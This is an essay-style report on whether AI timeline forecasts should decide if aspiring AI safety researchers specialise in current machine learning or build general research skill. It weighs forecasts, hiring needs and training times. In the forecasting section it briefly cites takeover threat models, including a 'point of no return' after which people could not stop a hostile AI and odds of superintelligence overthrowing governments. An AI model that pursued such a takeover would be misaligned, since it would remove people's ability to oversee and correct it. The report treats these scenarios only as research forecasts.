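# Should AI timelines decide whether a researcher specialises in current machine learning or builds general research skill?

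## The choice and why it is disputed

People who want to influence how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out, for instance through safety research, have to decide what to learn first. They can specialise in current machine learning (ML), the methods engineers use to train and test today's AI models, or build general research skill, which carries over between technical fields. A common rule bases the choice on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will transform the world. Under this rule, people should specialise if they expect the transformation soon and build general skill if they think it is far off. Researchers and career advisers disagree about how much timelines should affect the choice.

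In August 2021 Tom Lieberum, a master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam, raised this choice in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, titled *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* Recent progress had persuaded him that there was roughly a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. He had been planning to apply for a four-to-five-year PhD relevant to AI safety, probably on how neural networks generalise or on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and then become a research scientist. Now he was wondering about becoming an engineer, which seemed to need much less preparation.

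The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, so fifteen years would have counted as short.

Lieberum thought the answer depended on his personal fit for each job, what one more engineer or researcher would be worth in the years just before human-level AI, and how the value of an engineer in one year's time compared with that of a researcher in five or six years' time. He treated the last two separately because the value of each job might change once human-level AI was clearly approaching. He enjoyed research more, and his coding was probably weaker than that of the best applicants, though he thought he could fix that with practice.

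One reader replied that he should put less weight on time and ask which job would be easier to leave for the other, and which would turn out better if his forecast was wrong. Another advised choosing the job he was most likely to do exceptionally well. A third thought he had considered too few options and should apply to safety organisations and PhD programmes in the same round, take a job if he got one, and otherwise build skill in a PhD while reapplying. Another reply went against the common rule. If the chance of making AI safe was tiny with only 15 years to go, then most of the good he could do lay in worlds with more time, even if those were less likely.

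Lieberum answered that he didn't see the 15-year world as hopeless. He couldn't tell whether an engineer or a researcher would be more useful in it, except that an engineer could start sooner. With somewhat more time, he expected an extra researcher to be worth more. So if he was truly 50/50 about the short case, research looked like "the safer choice".

Lieberum became an engineer anyway. According to his CV, he spent the first half of 2022 on a grant, building software for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts inside a neural network do). That September, 13 months after he asked, he joined the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a research engineer. A PhD begun the same month would have ended between September 2026 and September 2027, and nobody can say what he would have done with it. But despite his job title, a good deal of his work has been research.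 The posts he has put his name to since then present new ways of breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces, and a negative result that led his team to move away from one of those methods.

### What the terms mean

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used "transformative AI" since 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and has complained that most people who encounter the definition misread it. The paper *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* found the term used for much smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and sometimes for AI systems that already exist. A less demanding definition gives an earlier date. The more demanding one fits the career question, and Ord offers a rough test for it: AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that is doubling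 the rate of scientific and technological progress.

AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches that threshold or another named one. Short timelines put most of the probability within about five years, or by 2031 counting from the end of 2026. Long timelines put most of it more than about fifteen years away, after 2041. Lieberum's forecast was neither, because it put half the probability on each side of the 15-year mark.

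Current-ML skill is the ability to train, modify, evaluate and run experiments on today's leading models with today's tools. Someone who has it can fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower task) without ruining its existing abilities, find out why a training run has stalled, or build a test of whether a model will help with something dangerous.

General research competence is the ability, in any technical field, to choose questions, design tests, reason with mathematics and statistics, judge evidence and write. Someone with it can turn a vague worry into a question an experiment could answer. They notice a rival explanation for a result and add the control that would rule it out. The hardest part to teach is probably research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing before seeing the results.

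The two definitions overlap. For example, an experimenter testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest trains one model with the new method and a baseline model the old way, repeats both runs from several random starting points, and reports how much the results vary. She needs current tools for this, but she takes these steps for statistical reasons that a chemist would recognise.

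Job titles do not separate the two kinds of skill neatly either. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave divides technical AI work into four skill sets: software engineering, ML implementation (turning a research idea into a working model), research direction (having good ideas and designing experiments), and theory. The first two are mostly current-ML skill and the last two mostly general competence, though research direction in ML requires some knowledge of ML. Gleave says research engineers have a lot of implementation skill and some software engineering, while researchers in deep learning, the branch of ML behind today's leading models, must be competent at both implementation and direction. Deep learning researchers therefore have to choose which skill to learn first and how far to develop each.

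### Who has to choose

Students face the question when they choose a degree. Career changers face it when they already have some of the skills they need. Lieberum was one of them. He took a physics degree, then spent a year teaching himself computer science and machine learning before he went to Amsterdam. Gleave writes that a software engineer can typically learn ML implementation, but that it is a very different style of development and takes time to get used to. Working researchers have to decide whether to spend a year retraining to work on current models or, if they started as engineers, whether to stop and learn to direct their own projects.

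The goal here is to influence how AI turns out. Someone choosing for income faces a different problem, because a salary starts with the first job and they keep what they earned in 2028 even if everything changes in 2030. Research influences the outcome only if it reaches people before they make the decisions it bears on. Much public advice about studying in the age of AI concerns jobs, so it doesn't fully apply to this choice. When Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award, warned against making life-altering decisions based on claims about AI, as Fortune (2026) reported, he was thinking of high school students deciding whether to continue their education. Income and influence can also conflict for one person. An engineer who leaves industry for a PhD may gain influence despite the massive pay cut that Gleave, Ortega and McGowan point out in *More people getting into AI safety should do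 a PhD*.

### The common rule and what it assumes

The rule is most convincing at the extremes. Suppose that by 2031 AI systems do nearly all AI research themselves. A student who begins a five-year research training now would finish at about that time. Another who spends six months learning to run experiments on current models would have more than four years to do useful work. Her skills would also suit the systems that end up mattering, since a different kind would have had little time to replace current ones. In 2025, Fortune quoted Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, making a blunt version of this case: "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD."

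Now suppose transformative AI arrives in 2045. The slow student finishes in 2031 and has 14 years to use what she learned. The fast one has a head start, but he has to replace much of his technique, perhaps more than once. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models or transformers, the network design they run on. LeCun's advice to students fits this half of the rule. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he tells them to "study things with a long shelf life" and recommends physics or electrical engineering. He also thinks new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity.

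Gleave and colleagues estimate that it takes around five years to become a research lead, someone who generates research ideas, picks among them and decides how to respond to results. They say that investing this time looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, the researcher would have about five years left to contribute after becoming a lead.

This reasoning rests on premises that people who use the rule seldom state. One is that general research skill takes much longer to learn than current machine learning. The figures in circulation seem to support this, but they measure different levels of ability. *ML Safety Research Advice*, GabeM's guide for people entering the field, allots 12 hours to the technical basics: five for intuition about ML, three for backpropagation (the procedure by which a network learns from its errors) and four for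 transformers and language models. That gives a beginner's grasp to a reader who already has some coding, calculus and linear algebra, whereas the five-year figure for general skill is the time it takes to become able to run a research programme. A fair comparison would set the five years against the time it takes to become a really good ML engineer, or the 12 hours against the time it takes to become merely useful as a researcher.

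The rule also depends on current techniques losing their value faster than general competence does. If today's techniques stayed useful for 20 years, there would be little reason to put off learning them, whatever one's timelines. Lieberum later commented on this distinction between perishable and lasting knowledge. He suggested reading textbooks before papers in a new field, and counted learning how to learn among the skills that stay useful for an extremely long time. That is plausible for a human career in ordinary times, but less certain if AI systems take over parts of research, because they could take over a lasting skill as easily as a perishable one.

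The choice is also disputed because a single date may not settle it for both kinds of skill. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists among the common mistakes using the same words to forecast very different things and assuming that capabilities arrive together. If AI wrote all experimental code by 2028 but chose research questions badly until 2035, an engineer's coding and a research lead's taste would have deadlines seven years apart. Someone choosing between them would then have no single answer to whether timelines are short. Multiplier, a newsletter, would replace the capability milestone with the question of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It argues that some of those decisions have probably been made already and others will come after transformative AI arrives.

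Finally, the rule treats specialising in current machine learning and building general research skill as separate courses of study. I expect practitioners to reject this premise first, and Gleave and colleagues reject something close to it.

They argue that nobody learns to generate good research ideas by aiming at it directly. People learn it by working on many projects and finding out which ideas hold up. A strong engineer gets through more ideas in the same time, and so has more to learn from. They even suggest that a future research lead might spend a year or two as a research contributor, carrying out other people's projects, because companies often teach engineering faster and better than a PhD does. But they think execution alone is usually not enough to teach someone to set a research agenda.

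### Three answers

Some people think timelines should decide the choice. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* ("argmax" means picking the option with the highest value) argues that most newcomers without research experience should plan differently depending on when they expect AGI to arrive, since a PhD in a top lab makes most people better at some aspects of research, while a job in emerging technology makes most people better at software engineering. It also warns against adjusting a forecast to justify a plan one already likes.

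A worked example in Multiplier shows how a date can change a decision. In the example, a two-year master's in public policy makes its holder 40% more effective per year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree equal five years with it. If the arrival date is instead spread over a range of years, the degree is slightly better. It becomes the worse choice if the early years, when fewer people are working on the problem, are given extra weight. The author concedes that these weights may be totally wrong. Because the example starts from a tie, any other consideration would also settle the decision.

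Others hold that timelines should count but will rarely decide the choice on their own. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That discount is small beside the gap between many people's best and second-best options, which he says is not uncommonly severalfold. A commenter under *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* makes the same point about research: if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's work, it could be worth having half as long to do it. But "rarely" is too strong for plans that take five to ten years to pay off. Ord's overall guess is that if such a plan was someone's best option before considering timelines, it would remain so only about half the time afterwards.

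The third answer is that personal fit and mentorship matter far more than timelines. Alex Lawsen, a former advising manager at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defended it in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He thinks many people shouldn't do a PhD whatever their timelines, and suspects that fit matters much more for this decision than for most. Employers' preferences partly support this view. The industry groups Gleave had spoken to slightly preferred to hire more researchers, but would rather hire a great research engineer than an average researcher. Mentors differ at least as much as students do. Gleave and colleagues write that testing an idea can take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often judge its promise at once, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback every week. They think the best opening on either path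 is usually far better than the median opening on the other.

One reader of Lawsen's post agreed that fit matters but argued that, because forecast AI timelines had shortened in the preceding few years, fewer people overall should start PhDs and the level of fit that justifies one should rise. Lawsen and the reader could both be right, because a higher bar changes the answer only for students who were just above the old one.

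## Which date matters, and how uncertain it is

How far a shorter forecast should raise that bar depends on which event it predicts. People use "timelines" for at least four events: AI doing most of the engineering in AI research, AI doing all of that research, transformative AI, and new methods replacing today's. Someone deciding what to learn needs to know each skill's deadline, meaning the date after which a human researcher can no longer affect the outcome by using that skill.

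### Which event ends which skill

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that, writing and debugging training code by hand, which makes up much of current-ML skill, is worth little. Knowing what to test, and whether a result means anything, could become more valuable for a while, because each idea takes less work to try.

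The same group calls its milestone for fully automated research Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. By then AI can also choose the questions and design the experiments, so general research skill is at risk along with current-ML skill.

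Both definitions compare AI working without people to people working without AI. A company past either milestone might still do better with people and AI together, so a skilled person's deadline could fall somewhat later than the milestone. A beginner's could fall earlier, because AI will beat a new graduate before it beats the world's best researchers, as the definition requires.

Ord uses transformative AI as his threshold because it would probably disrupt any plan that has not yet produced results, whatever skill the plan relies on. But a researcher could lose a job to AI years before people lose the ability to influence what happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AGI would be followed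 by a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI whose goal was to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the gap between the two is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

New methods could replace today's without AI reaching any of these milestones. If a new network design took over in 2029, much of what a specialist in the old one knew would become obsolete while human researchers were still in demand. Her general competence, including her ability to learn the new design, would hardly suffer. AGI forecasts are of little use in predicting when such a change will happen.

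Multiplier suggests estimating when the most important decisions will be made, instead of when AI will reach a given capability. It gives figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that show how much this changes. His views imply something like a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet he puts only 15% of the importance of all the decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

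The later dates are probably the right ones for planning a career in policy, but a researcher also has to consider whether her skill will still be useful by then. If AI takes over research in 2031, an experimenter's technique will do little for a decision in 2037, though her ability to judge evidence and explain it to a minister might still help. The deadline for a skill is the date when AI makes the human's contribution unnecessary or the date of the last important decision the skill could inform, whichever comes first.

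### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

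Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days later. The same week, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a warning as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects a longer wait, then debated Kokotajlo on the same podcast. Patel (2026) summarised that episode in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ord made his forecast earlier in the year, before METR's report.

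| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toby Ord, for Forethought | AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, with Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, with Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, across the group |
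| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, to Patel | An intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
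| Paul Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

Averaging these would be a mistake. The AI Futures Project's forecasts and Christiano's 1 in 3 both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so someone who thinks a slowdown is fairly likely should expect later dates. The chance that AI could do something also differs from the chance that it will. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of an actual takeover well below the chance of AI strong enough for one.

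### Broad or early?

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines, with real probability on both next year and the 2050s. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but among equals, they should be seeing more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

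His other reason is that most individual forecasters are very unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The research group Epoch AI summarised leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave ranges from years to centuries, and timelines shortened by about 30% between the two.

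People who now expect an early date think the missing evidence arrived in 2026. Patel starts from mathematics, where AI struggled with high school competition problems in 2024 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward) in 88 hours. He accepts Ord's point that AI shows little sign of asking powerful new questions or opening up new fields, but he thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Researchers at an AI laboratory mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works better, and they can test that. He also describes a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas, a kind of work AI does well.

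Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They then projected the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. An Anthropic graph of the share of its research that AI was doing pointed to late 2027.

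These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. They draw heavily on one company, and the authors say METR's report influenced their forecasts more than any other source. METR's own estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways.

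Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips and data, each improvement speeds up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and says the evidence doesn't support much more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

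The November evidence is a good reason to move probability towards the next few years, but a weaker reason to narrow the range. Forecasters who gave less than a 4% chance to what they now think happened have learned that AI is moving faster than they expected, and also that their model was unreliable. Ord's premise still holds too, since informed people still disagreed three weeks after METR published. Even the early camp's forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it takes longer.

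### The chance of being too late

To choose between the routes, a researcher can reduce the whole distribution to one number for each, the chance that the deadline comes before the training becomes useful. For Ord's five-year book that chance is 1 in 5, so 80% of its value remains.

When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution had its median in 2030. Ord divides it by US presidential term: 28% before January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four after that and 24% later. The same five-year project, if it starts in January 2027, ends in January 2032, three-quarters of the way through the term with 35%. Spreading that term's probability evenly gives 28 + (¾ × 35), or about 54%, by the end of the project, so the project keeps about 46% of its value. A little of the 28% belonged to 2026, which has almost passed, but removing it would change the answer by only a few points.

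The project does worse under Kokotajlo's newer forecast. He now thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, three years before the project would finish. If the arrival of such AI is the deadline, less than half the project's value is left by 2029, and the share keeps shrinking until 2032. In the debate, he and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. That may be right for policy, since either probability would justify a serious plan, but the gap between 20% and more than 50% is large for someone about to start a five-year training.

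Ord's calculation for a book is also too generous when applied to training. A book that comes out in time can have most of its effect soon afterwards, whereas a researcher who qualifies three months before the deadline gets only three months of use from five years of study. On Kokotajlo's older distribution, the chance of having any time after January 2032 is 46%, but the chance of having at least a year is 37%. On Ord's distribution, someone who finishes at the end of 2031 has an 80% chance of being in time and about an even chance of having six years or more.

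Someone who plans only on the median date would treat a project that ends in 2032 as worthless if the median is 2030 and as safe if it is 2038, but the project keeps 46% of its value in the first case and 80% in the second. Alexander's forecast for AGI gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a median of 2034. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is almost 40%, even though a five-year student who finishes by then would be more than two years ahead of the median.

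The most likely year can mislead even more. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who dropped out of a degree because of the title would have acted on a prediction that AI would probably be superhuman by the end of 2027, which the forecasters hadn't made.

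### When a better forecast would change the choice

Miles Brundage, who was then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that refining these forecasts has diminishing returns, because earlier work had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He also doubted that more precision would help people act. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images, and were confident about it, but this didn't help them prepare much. Someone still had to study each system as it appeared and work out its risks with other organisations.

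He thought most of what needs doing is the same whether AGI comes fairly soon or fairly late, except at extremes such as 1 year versus 100. One thing he said would change his mind is realistic cases in which timelines that differ within a reasonable range lead to substantially different policies.

The choice of what to learn is more likely than most policy questions to depend on the forecast, because the routes differ so much in length. Suppose the alternative to a five-year training is work that starts at once and keeps its full value. Under Ord's forecast, the training keeps 80% of its value, so it is worth doing only if it makes a person's work at least 1.25 times as valuable. Under Kokotajlo's older forecast, it keeps 46%, and the threshold rises to about 2.2 times. Someone who expects training to make them 1.5 or 2 times as useful should therefore train under Ord's forecast but start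 work under Kokotajlo's. Someone who expects a factor of 1.1 should start work under either forecast, and someone who expects a factor of five should train under either.

To affect this choice, a forecast also has to move probability across the years in which the two routes would finish. Moving the median from 2045 to 2060 makes little difference to someone choosing between six months of study and five years, because both routes will probably finish in time. Moving the deadline from May 2027 to March also makes little difference, because neither route would finish by either date. The dates that matter here are roughly mid-2027 to the early 2030s, which is the period forecasters in late 2026 disagree about most.

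So Brundage's argument is weaker for this choice now than when he made it. The extremes he set aside as a special case, 1 year and 100 years, are close to the two ends of Ord's 80% interval. He is probably still right that most people gain little from following every update. Waiting for the uncertainty to shrink is also a poor plan, because the student would learn neither skill in the meantime and the forecast may not narrow. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast for Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the range could easily widen, especially if the date seemed to be moving further away.

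## How long each kind of skill takes to learn

This report has so far compared about six months of studying current machine learning with about five years of building general research skill. Both figures depend on what the learner can already do and on what counts as having learned the skill. A good programmer may be able to run useful experiments on current models after only a few months. A researcher can do useful work on someone else's project years before she is ready to direct her own.

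### Working with current models

Reading papers is probably the quickest current-ML skill to learn. Practised readers look at the title and abstract, then the figures, then the few sections that matter to them, and stop once they have what they need, often within 15 minutes. Learning enough about a field to read at that speed takes longer. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith suggests reading ten or more of a subfield's main papers, until further reading adds little.

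Learning to code and debug training runs takes hundreds of hours. Rogers-Smith recommends practising by reimplementing published papers and trying to match their results. The learner knows that the method works and roughly how well it should do, so if her version does badly she can suspect her own code. Rogers-Smith quotes a hiring test from DeepMind, which was interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical ML paper in "a few hundred hours". Andy Jones of Anthropic had a harder test for people who could contribute from their first week, which was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major ML library or fix a serious bug in it.

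Estimates of how long these skills take to learn are rough. One self-study curriculum for research engineers suggested that a reader should be able to reimplement a paper in 10 to 20 hours. Its author admitted that the number was mostly made up after a reader pointed to an account of a replication that took 220 hours. The time varies a great deal with the paper. Analysing a model that someone else has trained is much quicker than testing a new training algorithm, and reproducing one graph is quicker than reproducing them all.

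A researcher can learn to write and run a simple model evaluation in days, but learning to spot subtle problems with it takes weeks or more. A few lines of code are enough to put questions to a model and count the right answers. But open models expect conversations in different formats, and the wrong format can lower a model's scores slightly without causing an error. An evaluator who misses this may report a weakness that the model doesn't have.

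Anyone can rent a processor and experiment on an openly available large model, but it is harder to learn to change the models that leading companies sell. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. He found that people who build safety measures into commercial models need senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. For example, they have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody can practise this outside the companies that sell these models.

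The self-study curriculum has seven levels, from the arguments about AI risk through basic Python to original experiments. Its author guesses that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours, so the whole curriculum would take at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or about five to eleven months at 30 hours a week. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, written by someone who does the job, advises newcomers to allow about a year for learning and job hunting together.

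Someone who finishes such a course is still a fairly inexperienced programmer, and employers care about programming experience. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view that a long history of writing code is the hard part, whereas "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* likewise says strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs at once, even without an ML background. Six months is therefore a fair estimate of the time it takes to learn current machine learning for people who have already spent years learning to program, but for everyone else it leaves out those years, which are the longest part of the training.

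### Why research taste is slow to develop

Much of general research skill can be learned through ordinary study. A course can teach statistics, and a good editor can show someone in an afternoon why a page is unclear. Research taste takes longer to learn. Chris Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that fully testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year.

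Taste also guides smaller decisions within a project, such as whether an odd result is worth a day's work or whether a planned experiment could settle anything. A learner gets feedback on these decisions within hours or days, so she can become good at planning individual experiments while she is still bad at planning a year of research.

Olah's exercises give the learner much more feedback, at some loss of quality. She lists her ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. If she writes down her own ratings first, she can learn something about her judgement from every disagreement. When someone else publishes an idea she once had, she can compare the result with what she expected. If fully testing an idea takes four months, she could test 15 in a row during a five-year PhD, while a mentor could rate 20 in an hour.

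But mentors can be wrong. When Olah posted the exercises on Twitter, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that everybody had at first dismissed most of his best ideas. Olah saw a lot of truth in this, but warned about survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to tell such stories. He suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own direction from the start, while others would thrive. He thinks the exercises helped him and "the occasional person" he mentored or managed, which isn't much evidence that they would save most people years.

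Good collaborators seem to help with more than taste. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei writes that they help researchers improve faster at every skill the work needs, from choosing topics to presenting the results. He found working closely with a very successful researcher a bit stressful but good for his taste, because such people aren't interested in small improvements on existing work.

People who train researchers give long estimates. Gleave and colleagues allow five years for becoming a research lead, and *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, 2024) says that developing the skills to contribute meaningfully takes years in most cases. MATS prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there" because its own research phase lasts only ten weeks. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed thought that even three months was often too short to tell whether someone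 could work independently or did well only under close supervision. These are all practitioners' impressions, and none comes from following comparable groups of learners through different kinds of training.

### Research leads, research contributors and what employers lack

How much research taste someone needs depends on the job. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021) for alignment researchers separates people who lead research from people who help carry it out, and Rogers-Smith copies most of this account into his own guide. In work on current models, a lead needs strong taste, strong knowledge of ML and AI safety, and moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill but only moderate taste and moderate knowledge of safety.

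Research leads and contributors each need some of the other's skill. A lead who can't run an experiment will choose projects that don't work in practice, and a contributor has to decide many times a week what to try next. Some employers barely separate the roles. OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone the same title, whereas DeepMind had research scientists and research engineers.

Most leads have PhDs, and Rogers-Smith suggests in his guide that this is because a PhD teaches research skills that are hard to learn otherwise. That may be so, but DeepMind required a PhD for the job in which it expected people to lead, and doctoral programmes choose applicants who are already good at research. Both would produce the same pattern even if the PhD taught very little. Rogers-Smith also counts ten people without PhDs who were leading research in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding. He adds that several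 of them might do much better work in five years if they took a PhD instead.

Contributor jobs hardly exist in theoretical work. As of May 2022, the guide listed only one organisation that offered them, the Alignment Research Center. A theorist therefore usually has to choose her own questions from the start, before she has learned to judge which are worth pursuing. This is a serious drawback if time is short, because a novice experimenter can at least be useful to somebody else while she learns.

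Employers' needs have changed somewhat. For its 2024 report, MATS interviewed 31 people and found that most organisations wanted what it called Iterators, researchers who run many experiments quickly and learn from each. MATS thought that Iterators hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more of extra training. There was much less demand for Connectors, who link theory to experiments and propose new research agendas. Many small organisations already had one, usually the founder. One interviewee said that for another person with big ideas to be useful, the ideas "would have to be really good".

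By late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but Teichman found that they were shortest of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire applicants who need little supervision. He describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill in short supply and the hardest to develop. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more day-to-day experiments. These are employers' predictions, and Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

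The shortage of supervisors adds a delay that curricula don't account for. After six months, a newcomer may be able to help on a project but find nobody with time to supervise her. According to Teichman, employers trust a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the applicant more than they trust interviews, credentials or even publications. The newcomer can get one only by working with such a person, so a short research programme may do more for her than another few months of private study.

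### Learning before producing

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that people early in their careers need to be in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode. He wrote that they should first learn whatever helps them personally to understand AI safety, and not worry yet about contributing to it. He recommended a good graduate school for this.

Critch's main worry was self-deception. A junior researcher who feels her work has to help with safety may persuade herself that it does, whatever the work is. If enough people do this, companies fill up with staff who care about safety but aren't making anything safer, and everyone feels more secure than they should. Critch compared them to environmentalists who study the roots of one arbitrary tree species and say they are working on climate change. He didn't object to studying the tree, as long as nobody pretended it would stop climate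 change.

A reader replied that someone who mostly consumes existing work gets no practice at producing valuable research and doesn't find out whether it suits her. The reader had known people who absorbed a lot of material during their studies, then got completely lost when they had to find and study a problem nobody had written about. The reader thought that doing research is sometimes the only way to learn it.

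Critch and the reader disagree less than they seem to. Critch headed his first step "Learn by doing", and said it was fine to learn by producing things of little value to anyone else. A student who repeats a published experiment on a new model satisfies both of them. They disagree mainly about how much of the early years should go into making things, and the reader has the better case. Studying a problem someone else has solved gives no practice at finding new ones, and people who turn out to dislike research are better off learning that within a few months than after a few years.

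Critch's advice also has a bigger downside when time is short. A learner whose early projects help only herself will have contributed nothing if the deadline arrives in year three. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, says the best mentors are often outside AI safety. But because PhDs are long and timelines short, he advises students to check that a supervisor would be keen to oversee some relevant work. Rogers-Smith, whose view is closer to Critch's, tells students not to worry about whether their first projects help with alignment and to choose topics that interest their supervisor, because they will get more feedback. But he fears that people who spend a couple of years building skills may never move on to the work they were preparing for.

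### Whether the two skills come together

Ngo thinks even people drawn to theory should work with models regularly. In his view, junior researchers should assume that conceptual work is useless until it results in code or a proof, and that they will have to produce the code or proof themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, which means working out how AI could lead to catastrophe. He adds that deep learning is a much shallower subject than physicists and mathematicians expect. People from those fields can start research in it with first-year university mathematics and learn the rest as they need it, but they need to be able to code.

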